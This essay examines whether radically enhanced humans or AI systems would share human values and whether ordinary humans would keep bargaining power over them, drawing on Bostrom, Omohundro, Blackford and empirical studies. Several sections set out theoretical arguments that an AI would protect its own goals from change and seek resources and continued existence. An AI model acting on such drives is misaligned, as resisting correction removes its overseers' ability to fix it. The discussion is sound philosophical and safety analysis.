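# Whether Enhanced Beings Would Share Human Values, and Whether Ordinary Humans Could Still Bargain with Them

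## Enhanced beings and the two questions they raise

Human enhancement is any change that raises a person's capacities above what they would otherwise have been. Most enhancement so far has been modest, but philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also debate a more extreme prospect, in which some beings far exceed everyone else through altered genes, brain implants, computer copies of human brains or close integration with AI. AI systems that were never human could reach the same position. In each case, the fate of ordinary humans depends on what the stronger beings want and whether ordinary humans still have anything to bargain with.

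In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, a hundred thousand have enhanced minds and bodies. They can master a profession in a week and stay healthy for two centuries. The law treats them like everyone else, with one vote each and the same courts, taxes, and rules on property and contract. For a while, this equal treatment works about as well as it does between gifted and average people now. Then the enhanced people come to own most of the companies, because they run them better, and to draft most of the legislation, because few others can understand it. After some decades, they no longer need the rest of the population as workers, customers or soldiers.

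The other 99% of adults still have 99% of the votes, but those votes count only as long as the people who control the courts, the police and the power supply carry out the result. Whether the majority continues to live well depends on whether the hundred thousand enhanced adults still want things compatible with that, and on whether the majority can withhold anything they need.

### The routes and where they stand

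Embryo selection is the one form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a company reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose which one to implant. The embryos are ranked by polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants. Porneso writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that a single height variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy. He says that such scores explain about 10% of a trait's variation on average, and that parents ideally need at least five embryos because siblings' scores are similar.

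The American company Nucleus Genomics reports a higher figure for intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model explains about 19% of the cognitive variation among family members. Among ten embryos, the top scorer should have an IQ about 7.2 points above that of an average one and 14.3 points above that of the lowest scorer. These are calculations, and nobody has followed the resulting children to check them. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the embryo with the highest adult IQ; the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) had already concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening at all. Parents still buy it. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) gives a price of about $40,000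 for Nucleus's package of IVF and screening.

Choosing from more embryos would not help much, because the top score rises slowly as the batch grows. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best embryo out of a hundred would score only about 12 points above average, based on the company's own numbers.

Editing could go further than selection, since it can introduce variants that neither parent carries, but it is not ready for clinical use. In a study published in *Nature* in September 2026, a team led by the cell biologist Dieter Egli edited fertilised human eggs with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that in some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended change. But the editor also caused unpredictable alterations, including some large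 chromosomal deletions, and left some embryos with different changes in different cells. Egli concludes that nobody can currently do this safely for patients. His team also targeted only three well-studied genes, whereas the Nucleus model for intelligence draws on about seven million variants. Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* notes that neither the UK nor Australia permits clinical editing of embryos. D'Agostino reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has nonetheless backed Preventive, a startup that researches embryo editing.

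The most ambitious genetic proposals combine many changes at once. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) estimates how much this could raise IQ. A genetic score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one third with IQ, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that small effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them, and they may not. Another bottleneck is that biologists don't fully understand how to put the resulting cell into the chemical state from which a healthy child can develop.

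Brain implants let some people with paralysis control computers, but no implant makes a healthy person much cleverer. Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2024 that existing devices provided fewer than 10,000 connections, that a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and that electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded from. Brain emulation, in which a computer program reproduces the workings of a particular brain, is further off, and nobody has emulated a human brain. One obstacle Benson-Tilsen lists is that thinking depends on processes in neurons that take more than about five seconds, and researchers know little about them.

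Union with AI exists only in a loose form, with people consulting AI systems through screens and speech. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a direct link to the brain would add much, because programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals in ways a brain could use. Better AI might remove that obstacle, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2024.

AI has advanced fastest. In late 2026, the strongest systems match or beat specialists at many intellectual tasks, though no public system is yet a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. On present evidence, the first vastly more powerful party that ordinary humans have to deal with is more likely to be an AI system than an enhanced person. Much of the literature, however, takes enhanced people as its central case.

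### How much enhancement counts as radical

A small enhancement, such as seven extra IQ points, would not create a new kind of being. The philosopher Nicholas Agar separates moderate enhancement, which takes abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, recounts Agar's yardsticks: the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt, and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford says that someone who ran 100 metres in 9.2 seconds with the help of a drug would fall in a grey area, while someone who ran like a cheetah would clearly be radically enhanced.

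By this standard, every enhancement on sale today is moderate. Benson-Tilsen's 50-point gain is also moderate if it starts from an average embryo, because about one person in two thousand already has an IQ of 150. His actual goal is people seven standard deviations above the mean, whom chance would produce about once in a trillion births, or several times the number of humans who have ever lived. That level is at or past the edge of the radical category. Moderate enhancement could still shift power if enough people had it and the rest did not, but societies have long experience with very clever minorities. They have no experience with radically enhanced ones.

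The usual word for a radically enhanced being is "posthuman". Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, often mean by it a being that is "no longer unambiguously human", as Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, reports. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, is more exact. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities:

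- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or mathematics
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people

Under Bostrom's definition, a being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. A person who was still vigorous at 170 would qualify even with an ordinary intellect. Read literally, the definition would also include an AI system whose general intellect far exceeded any human's. It does not specify what a posthuman wants. Bostrom describes one who is always ready to feel with people in misfortune and to help them, but he stipulates this as part of an attractive example. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for humans, but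 he sets aside the question of conflict between humans and posthumans.

### Values, interests and beliefs

A value is something a being wants for its own sake. People want most things as a means to something else. Bostrom makes the related point that health and money normally make a life go better but don't have to, since a person might be robbed and murdered for their money. If enhanced people stopped caring about money because they no longer needed it, their values might not have changed.

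The same goes for much of what they did with their time. Early in Bostrom's story of becoming posthuman, a person gives up weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends to discuss more serious things with. That person may value friendship as much as before, but the old friends have still lost a friend.

Differing beliefs are another source of disagreement that people easily mistake for a clash of values. Suppose the enhanced minority wants to close a chemical plant and the neighbours want to keep it. Both may want healthy children, and may disagree only because the minority knows more toxicology. Evidence can settle a dispute like this if both sides can follow it. Ordinary humans often couldn't, so they would find it hard to tell whether the minority had different values or just knew more.

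A being has an interest in whatever would make its life go better or worse. Two groups can agree on values and on all the facts and still have opposed interests. Suppose everyone in the country of ten million wants a long and healthy life for their own family, but a reservoir doesn't hold enough water for both the enhanced, who need it to cool the computers that run part of their thinking, and the farmers downstream, who need it for their crops.

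Whether the two sides in this example share values depends on what "sharing" means. Each side wants its own families to thrive, so they conflict even though their wants can be described in the same way. If both sides wanted all families to thrive equally, they would still have to divide the water, but they would be working on the same problem. Most people have a mixture of these values, caring somewhat about strangers and far more about their own. So even if enhancement left human values intact, the partiality would survive along with the kindness. Ordinary humans would be protected by care, the weight that a stronger being gives to their welfare for its own sake, which is more specific than similarity of values.

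Different values need not cause trouble. A group that cared only about proving theorems would have no conflict with farmers until it wanted their land for power stations. Blackford thinks radically enhanced people might have strikingly different values from ordinary humans, and might also judge the results of enhancement differently, because different experiences would have shaped them. How each route to enhancement might change people's values is a separate question from what would follow if it did.

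### Four combinations

Leverage is anything a party can withhold or inflict that gives the other side a reason to offer it terms, such as labour, votes that officials respect, or the ability to cut off a water supply. Ordinary humans might keep or lose their leverage, and enhanced beings might or might not share their values, so there are four possible cases.

If enhanced beings shared human values and ordinary humans kept their leverage, relations between them would look something like politics between rich and poor citizens of a working democracy. The two groups would often clash over water, land and taxes, and the enhanced would probably win more than their share of these disputes. Ordinary humans could still expect tolerable terms, and if the enhanced turned out to care less than everyone had thought, the majority could strike or vote them out.

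Without leverage, ordinary humans would depend on the enhanced and have no way to enforce a promise or correct a later change of heart. They might still live very well, perhaps better than anyone does today, if the values the enhanced share with them include a good deal of care. The outlook is worse if "shared values" means only that the enhanced favour their own as much as people always have, since people with thoroughly human values have enslaved others for most of recorded history.

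If enhanced beings had different values from ordinary humans, but ordinary humans kept some leverage, relations between the two would resemble those between hostile states that need each other's exports. Ordinary humans could expect deals roughly as good as what they had to offer or threaten, but not favours. The enhanced beings would always have a reason to find substitutes for whatever ordinary humans supplied, so the terms could worsen over time without anyone breaking an agreement.

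If enhanced beings don't share human values and ordinary humans have no leverage over them, what happens to ordinary humans depends on whether they are in the way. The enhanced beings might leave them alone if doing so required little sacrifice. Otherwise, they might take a reservoir that humans depend on, even without malice.

The answers to both questions are matters of degree, and each can affect the other. People who hold leverage now can use it to influence what later beings want, for example through laws on which genetic edits parents may buy or rules on how companies train AI. Beings who care about ordinary humans also have a reason to leave them some leverage. Still, answering one question does not answer the other. Even if every sufficiently intelligent being arrived at the same values, that alone would not enable ordinary humans to enforce a contract. Evidence that weak parties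 bargain surprisingly well would likewise not show what strong parties want.

The route to enhancement also affects both shared values and bargaining power. A child from a selected embryo grows up in a human family, which is some reason to expect familiar values. Growing up also takes about twenty years, so everyone else has time to adjust. An emulation would start with a human mind too, but its owner could make as many copies as the hardware allowed. A hundred thousand emulations could become a hundred million, and if the law gave each copy a vote, the ten million ordinary humans would lose their majority. Developers can copy AI systems just as easily, and AI systems don't grow up among humans.

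## Whether greater intelligence leads to the same values

If intelligence by itself led every mind to the same values, a mind's origins would matter much less. Selected children, emulations and AI systems would all come to want the same things once they could think well enough. The argument that this would happen needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they are the same for every being.
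2. Beings that reason well enough find them.
3. Beings that find them want to act on them.

All three premises have to hold, since a highly intelligent being that found the moral truths but didn't care about them would be no closer to sharing anyone's values. People who find the argument reassuring usually also assume that the values everyone reached would be good for ordinary humans, which is doubtful.

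### Testing the premises

Philosophers have disputed the first premise for centuries. Blackford rejects it, and doubts that it even makes sense to say that a goal binds people regardless of what they desire or value. Others accept moral truths but think they depend on attitudes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe one such view, Sharon Street's constructivism, which holds that the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the moral attitudes beings actually have. A species with a different evolutionary history would have had different attitudes, so different things would have been right for it. Two perfect reasoners who started with different attitudes could then disagree forever without either making a mistake. Enhanced humans would at least start from human attitudes, while an AI system would do so only to the extent that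 its training had given it some.

If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, cleverer beings seem likely to be better at finding them. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) suggests that the big philosophical questions may remain open because humans aren't clever enough to answer them. But moral reasoning mostly starts from judgements people already find convincing, and those may be poor evidence. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, these judgements were shaped by natural selection, which favours beliefs that help creatures reproduce, whether or not they are true. Dale and Saad compare this to believing that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true by luck, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it.

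If all moral judgements are like the baobab belief, a superintelligence would have more reasoning power than humans but no better evidence. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial, and they regard the sweeping versions as the least plausible. A narrower version might discredit only some judgements, in which case better reasoners could correct human mistakes. Measured links between intelligence and moral attitudes would not settle the question, because intelligent people might agree with each other for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

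Followers of the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagree about the third premise. Hume held that action requires a desire as well as beliefs. On his view, a being could know everything, reason faultlessly and want anything at all. Kant held that reason itself places requirements on the will, so a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, superintelligent beings would be extraordinarily moral. They might also reject the values their makers had given them as irrational.

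The weak point in the Kantian case is the step from intelligence to rationality. Rationality in Kant's sense may already include a good deal of morality, and a being could be skilled at planning and prediction without that morality. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that the Kantian argument would apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine might be extremely good at reshaping its surroundings without being such an agent. The writer also finds it hard to believe that programs built for purposes as different as winning at chess, fighting wars and comforting lonely people would all want the same things.

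### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this suspicion into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and his "final goals" are values in the sense used so far. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

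This argument depends heavily on the narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants, which is the ability that would make him powerful.

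The thesis also does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, a highly intelligent being might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs. So even if moral knowledge always motivates to some degree, which would make the third premise of the convergence argument partly true, a superintelligence could still ignore it.

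The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. It matters most for AI systems, whose designers could in principle give them almost any combination of intelligence and goals. Enhanced humans would start from a small part of that range. Bostrom notes that Hannah Arendt, the philosopher, and Benny Hill, the comedian, seem vastly different to us, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He thinks an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copied and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, although copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence would not guarantee that enhanced humans have good values, but that gives little reason to expect bizarre ones.

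Bostrom expects intelligent beings to seek some of the same means even if their goals are very different. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, better technology and continued existence, so these beings would tend to seek all three and could end up competing for them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

A mind might start out with strange goals and outgrow them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thinks a capable AI system would try to prevent this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he defines AI drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he includes a system's tendency to protect its own goals.

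To see why, let U measure how good an outcome is by the agent's present goals, and let V measure it by the goals the agent would have after some change. If the agent keeps its goals, it will later pick the plan that does best on U. If it changes them, it will pick the plan that does best on V. It has to make the decision now, so it judges both plans by U:

E[U | the plan that is best for U] ≥ E[U | the plan that is best for V]

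E is the expected value. The inequality always holds, because no plan can score higher on U than the best plan for U. The standard illustration is a pacifist who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would be glad afterwards if he took it, but he refuses because, when he decides, he wants nobody to die and can foresee that the pill would lead to deaths.

The argument assumes that an agent's goals affect the world only through the plans the agent chooses, and that isn't always true. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its goals and shows this to its rivals so that they will be afraid to harm it. In Bostrom's more cooperative example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify the change. Enhanced beings that wanted a deal with ordinary humans could make themselves trustworthy this way, provided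 the humans had some way to verify the change in the enhanced beings' minds.

A second assumption is that the agent has a definite U to protect. Omohundro expects early AI systems to have goals buried in their algorithms, but he thinks they would try to make those goals explicit and consistent, since inconsistent agents are open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle and never be better off. Bostrom is less convinced that this pressure is strong, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies can often save itself the effort of fixing them. If he is right, an AI system's goals might stay unclear and inconsistent for a long time, and they could change during that time.

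Humans protect their goals less strongly because they are muddled in this way. Bostrom notes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and that these goals can contradict one another. People also change some of their goals on purpose. For example, people who don't much like children sometimes decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. The reasoning above implies that they should avoid parenthood, as the pacifist avoids the pill. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who loves a child, or want a life that involves loving one. Blackford similarly notes that children generally want to grow up even though they have some idea that their priorities will change.

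Enhanced humans might therefore let their values drift at first, as people do now. Some, most likely emulations, might later gain the ability to inspect and edit their own motives. They could then start to protect their goals, as Omohundro's agents would, but those goals would be whatever they wanted by then. If they had already stopped caring about ordinary humans, the new stability would make things worse by preserving that indifference.

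### Agreement that doesn't protect humans

Even if all three premises of the convergence argument were true, ordinary humans might not like the result. Many moral philosophers think the correct values are impartial, so that everyone's welfare counts equally. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, think evolutionary debunking undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence. Suppose every sufficiently intelligent being does become impartially benevolent, and a reservoir can either keep ten thousand farmers in business or cool the computers that run a million emulated minds. If the emulations' lives are as good as the farmers', and each emulation would lose as much as each farmer by going without the water, impartial beings would give it to the emulations. They would regret the harm to the farmers and try to compensate them, which is better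 than indifference.

In this example everyone has the same moral status. Ordinary humans would fare worse if, under the true morality, more capable beings had higher moral status. Dale and Saad mention that debunking arguments could also target people's beliefs that humans have special standing. An AI system that found such an argument convincing might drop those beliefs while keeping the rest of its morality.

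Some humans have already reasoned their way to values that rank humanity low. In a book that Blackford discusses, Ted Chu argues that humans should serve a cosmic process of evolution by creating new kinds of intelligent being. Chu values human happiness, peace and prosperity as contributions to that process, not as ultimate ends. Blackford sees no reason why anyone must adopt this goal. But a superintelligence that did adopt it would share a human author's goal, and ordinary humans would have little to gain from that.

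### When a change of values is learning

So far the standard of comparison has been what ordinary humans want now. That may be too strict, since people can be wrong about what is worth wanting, especially when they have never experienced it. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* makes this point using the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value. Under this theory, something is a value for a person if they would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking about it. The theory refers to wanting to want because people have cravings they would rather be without, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette.

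On Lewis's theory, people can have values they know nothing about. Bostrom concludes that some things posthumans would care about may already be values for people today, who can't yet appreciate them. If so, enhanced beings who pursued those things would have learned something about human values rather than diverged from them.

Nicholas Agar, by contrast, defends species relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, agrees with him that there is little basis for assuming posthumans would enjoy what humans enjoy. She points out that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but few people take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), which reconstructs Agar's reasoning, notes that his view allows that all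 species might have some things in common, such as experiencing pain.

Bostrom's story of becoming posthuman offers a test of the two views. Early on, the enhanced person starts to hear layers of structure in music that used to go unnoticed. By the age of 170, that person listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. Suppose this person is a pianist who used to play Mozart duets with her sister, and that the sister was never enhanced.

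Lewis's theory suggests that the pianist has learned something, because if she had known the new music perfectly before her enhancement and thought about it clearly, she would probably have wanted to love it. But she could not have known it perfectly without a different brain, and the change that gave her this brain might also have altered what she wanted. If the operation had improved her ear but, as a side effect, made her despise all older music, she would be just as pleased with it afterwards. The pacifist would also approve of his new desires after taking his pill. Lewis's test is supposed to improve a person's knowledge and reasoning without changing anything else about them. That may be impossible with radical enhancement, so the test defines learning clearly but gives no reliable way to recognise it.

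Agar would judge the case by human standards. Mozart's music matters to humans because of how they hear, feel and live, and something only a posthuman can hear may be worth nothing to humans. This explains why the sister might see only a loss better than it explains why the pianist should see one. Music lovers already want to hear more in music than they do, and Blackford argues that human values may include a wish to get beyond human limits. A related reply to Agar, in an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is that someone who becomes posthuman may lose things humans value but gain other valuable things, which could be a good trade.

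The appeal to species is also shaky. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and he thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that the barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those between people of different cultures or classes. The pianist could presumably still have children with an ordinary man, and her sister would still find her musical tastes just as strange. The strangeness comes from how far her experience has moved from her sister's, and that can happen within a species.

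Lewis and Agar both ask what is valuable for a person or a kind of being, so their views mostly leave out the sister. She could accept that the pianist now finds the duets dull. If the pianist still comes every Sunday to play them because her sister enjoys it, her taste has changed but she still cares about her sister. If she no longer minds whether her sister is lonely, she has lost that care, which is a different kind of change. It is hard to believe that the pianist, before she changed, would have wanted to lose it if she were thinking clearly.

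The pianist might have her own reason to resist that second change. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* points out that people who regard certain attitudes as part of who they are will find radical enhancement less attractive if it might change those attitudes. But people can only resist a change they see coming. L. A. Paul, a philosopher whom Blackford cites, calls an experience "transformative" if it teaches people something they couldn't learn any other way and also changes the standards by which they judge the experience. Parenthood may be like this, but prospective parents can at least talk to other parents, while the first radically enhanced people would have no one to ask.

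### Ordinary drift between generations

Values also change without enhancement. Blackford says that if earlier generations had predicted the future better, they might have prevented changes that most people now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. A reviewer of Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, makes a similar point about abilities. Computers have extended human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible in the late eighteenth century, and the reviewer asks whether someone who foresaw them then would have been right to condemn them.

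The economist Robin Hanson argues that human descendants will come to have different values whether or not they are enhanced, and that over enough generations the differences could become very large. He therefore thinks it is unfair to compare the values of enhanced beings or AI systems with those of people alive today and treat every difference as a loss. He would compare them instead with the values that ordinary descendants would have had anyway. Hanson also thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values.

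Hanson is right about the baseline, but the comparison suits children from selected embryos better than AI systems, because those children would grow up in human families like every earlier generation. Blackford worries most about how much change radical enhancement could bring in a short time. He also thinks it would be a serious problem if enhanced and ordinary people lost the spontaneous empathy that most humans now feel for each other. Grandparents in past generations often disapproved of their grandchildren's opinions, but they could usually count on some affection from them.

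The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written in reply to Hanson, accepts that the worry about AI values extends to humans. If a small difference in values is dangerous in a being powerful enough to remake the world, it is also dangerous in a human with that much power. But he does not conclude that people should be relaxed about whatever comes next. Some possible successors would care only about things that people today could see no value in, such as an endless supply of paperclips, and a person can object to that future without being prejudiced against different kinds of minds.

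## How enhancement could change a person's values

An enhanced human starts with a human upbringing, which a newly built AI system lacks. Benson-Tilsen, who works on increasing human intelligence, gives this as his main reason for expecting less value drift (change over time in what a being wants for its own sake) from enhanced people than from AI. Enhanced people would still have a childhood, a stomach, a body with human sensations and the built-in empathy that most people have. Enhancement would alter only a few of these things.

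Biology also slows the process. A person has only two hands, a skull of limited size and very little ability to rewire their own neurons by thought. Benson-Tilsen adds that researchers could change a few more genes at a time and see how people turned out, whereas AI developers may not know which change will suddenly produce a far more capable system. He makes an exception for brain emulation, which he expects to cause more value drift than any other method.

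These are good reasons to expect enhanced people to start with familiar values. But those values need not be kind, and they could still diverge from other people's in four ways. People who choose enhancement might already differ from everyone else. The procedure might alter traits other than the one it targets. Enhanced people might rise to a position from which others seem less important. They might also think longer or more clearly about what they want and change their minds.

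### Who chooses enhancement

The first enhanced people could have unusual values as a group even if enhancement itself changed no one's values, because they won't be a random sample of humanity. If most people think enhancement is dangerous or wrong, those who choose it will tend to care less than others about danger or disapproval. Some may also care less about other rules, including rules that protect weaker people.

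In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen considers whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make a catastrophe caused by AI more likely. He lists every reason he can think of that it might, including some he doesn't believe. One is that adopters may be "transgressive", or inclined to ignore reasons for holding back. They might be reckless, selfish or overconfident. With embryo selection, the parents choose, and he suggests that parents who ignore norms might also try to enlist their children in their own causes.

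Some evidence supports the premise that enhancement goes against a norm. Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi (2020) note in *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement* that the few earlier studies suggested most of the public found such enhancement unacceptable. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

The evidence that people with such traits are keener on enhancement is weak. In an online study, *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (2023), narcissistic and manipulative people were somewhat more willing to use it, but those traits no longer predicted willingness once the researchers controlled for age, other personality traits and interest in science fiction. A study led by the psychologist Schönthaler fits Benson-Tilsen's worry better. People who put less weight on the welfare of others,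 and more on their own success, were more willing to use low-effort methods such as pills. Schönthaler's team described the links as relatively weak, according to PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself*.

In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) asked participants in two laboratory studies, of 203 and 197 people, whether they would be willing to use methods ranging from memory training to brain implants. Interest in science fiction consistently predicted their answers, though the effect was small. Neither personality nor intelligence was a consistent predictor.

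So the typical volunteer looks more like a science fiction fan than a villain. But saying yes to a hypothetical question is much easier than travelling abroad for an illegal procedure. Methods that are easy to get don't filter people much. For example, *Effects of Appearance- and Performance-Enhancing Drugs on Personality Traits* cites a figure of 6.2% of university students in the UK and Ireland using the stimulant modafinil, which is too many for them all to be a fringe of rule-breakers.

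Suppose, for example, that willingness to seek enhancement correlates weakly (0.2) with willingness to break rules, and that both follow a bell curve. If only the keenest 0.1% of people are enhanced, they will on average be about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean in willingness to break rules. If half the population is enhanced, the enhanced half will average only about a sixth of a standard deviation above the mean, and those who refuse will average the same distance below it.

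### Side effects on other traits

Developers can only increase what they can measure, so Benson-Tilsen expects them to amplify IQ, which he treats as separate from kindness, conscientiousness and control of one's emotions. He compares the danger to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. The child could badly hurt people without wanting anything new, though not much would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control.

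In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, his companion essay in favour of amplification, Benson-Tilsen answers that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks too, so cleverer people should get better at them. That is plausible for judgement about complicated problems, but less so for self-control, which plenty of brilliant people lack.

Genetic enhancement could also change other traits directly, because one DNA variant often affects several traits. Embryo selection relies on polygenic scores. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) presents evidence from two groups of siblings that these scores reflect direct effects of genes on ability, not just family background. Researchers can look for side effects by checking what else the scores predict.

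Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) did this for politics in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*. They studied more than 300 families with biological or adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about their political views in their early thirties. The researchers divided the genetic score's effect on political views by its effect on IQ, which gives the change in views for each unit of IQ that comes from the genes. Which of the parents' genes a child inherits is random, so adjusting for the parents' scores removes the influence of upbringing.

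On this measure, 15 extra IQ points (one standard deviation) moved people's views 0.54 standard deviations to the left. When the researchers instead compared siblings by their measured IQ, the figure was 0.26. If the score affected politics purely by raising intelligence, the two figures should roughly match. Some of the variants may also affect political views in other ways, such as through personality. The difference may also be due to chance, since the sample was too small for the genetic method to give a precise estimate.

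Either way, choosing among embryos would have only a modest side effect on political views. Nucleus estimates that picking the best of ten embryos gains about seven IQ points. A gain of that size would shift average political views by an eighth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

Larger genetic changes could do more damage. In a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's proposals, another writer recalled experiments that made neural stem cells in mice divide more times than usual. The mice grew bigger but disordered brains and became antisocial and aggressive, although mice normally like living in groups. Benson-Tilsen aims for seven standard deviations above the mean partly because people at six already exist, and he thinks fifteen would probably be more like the mice.

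He also suggests finding out which genetic variants make people sociopaths and selecting mildly against them, although he finds the idea distasteful. This would be slow, because nobody can tell how kind an embryo will be until it has grown up.

### A changed position in society

Many enhanced people would presumably become rich. Someone who earns a lot pays more tax, lives among other successful people and seldom needs a neighbour's help. This could change how they see ordinary people's problems, even if the enhancement itself did not affect their empathy.

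Chance picks lottery winners, so researchers can study them to separate the effect of money from that of intelligence. Edwards and colleagues cite lottery research by Powdthavee and Oswald suggesting that higher income makes people more right-wing. High intelligence and the income it brings may therefore move political views in opposite directions.

Raymond Fisman and three colleagues studied students at Yale Law School, a group already on its way to power. They tested 208 students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other Americans, according to Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The researchers varied the cost of giving, so that giving money away shrank the total in some rounds and keeping it shrank the total in others, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other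 Americans*.

Suppose a participant has $11, and the stranger gets ten cents for each dollar the participant gives up. Someone who cares about equality will give up $10, so that both end up with $1. Someone who cares about efficiency, meaning the largest total, will keep all $11. Now suppose the stranger gets ten dollars for each dollar given up. The person who cares about equality will give up $1, so that both have $10. The person who cares about efficiency, if not too selfish, will give up all $11, and the stranger will get $110.

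Boston University reports that the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one. Undergraduates at Berkeley favoured it by about three to two, and the American public split about evenly. The Yale students were also less fair-minded than the public, according to the abstract quoted in *The wealthy are different from you and me* (Bownds, 2015). This means they gave the stranger's payoff less weight relative to their own. Daniel Markovits, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News that this was "an eliteness effect", because the results also held among people with graduate degrees who earned more than $100,000.

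The study can't show whether privilege made these students favour efficiency or whether people who favour efficiency are more likely to get into Yale. The students' preferences did carry over into their careers, since those who favoured equality were more likely to later work for non-profit organisations.

Ordinary humans would do well under an elite that valued efficiency if they got more out of each dollar than the elite, as the stranger in the experiment sometimes did. But enhanced people could often do more with money, land or water than anyone else, so by this standard they could keep nearly everything and believe they were doing the right thing.

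Enhanced people's values would also depend on how others treated them. Benson-Tilsen points out that society has little experience of supporting very unusual minds, teaching them values or noticing when they lie. A teacher may struggle to defend a moral rule to a child who can see five exceptions to it. He also suspects that a miserable upbringing turns some very bright children against society, though he doesn't know whether this happens to 4% of them or 40%. Enhanced children would have plenty of equally clever friends if enhancement became common, but if it stayed controversial, people might persecute them, and they might become selfish or nihilistic in response.

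The values of unenhanced people could change too. Benson-Tilsen worries that they might feel they no longer had any say in their own future, and might give up some of their values as a result. The two groups' values would then diverge even if the enhanced kept theirs.

### Longer or better reflection

People sometimes change their values by thinking about them. A more intelligent person may notice that two of their principles conflict, or that a rule they grew up with has no good justification. Someone who lives for two centuries has more time to notice such things. Benson-Tilsen relies on a similar idea when he argues that even values depend on understanding. If he is right, the values of more and less intelligent people should already differ somewhat.

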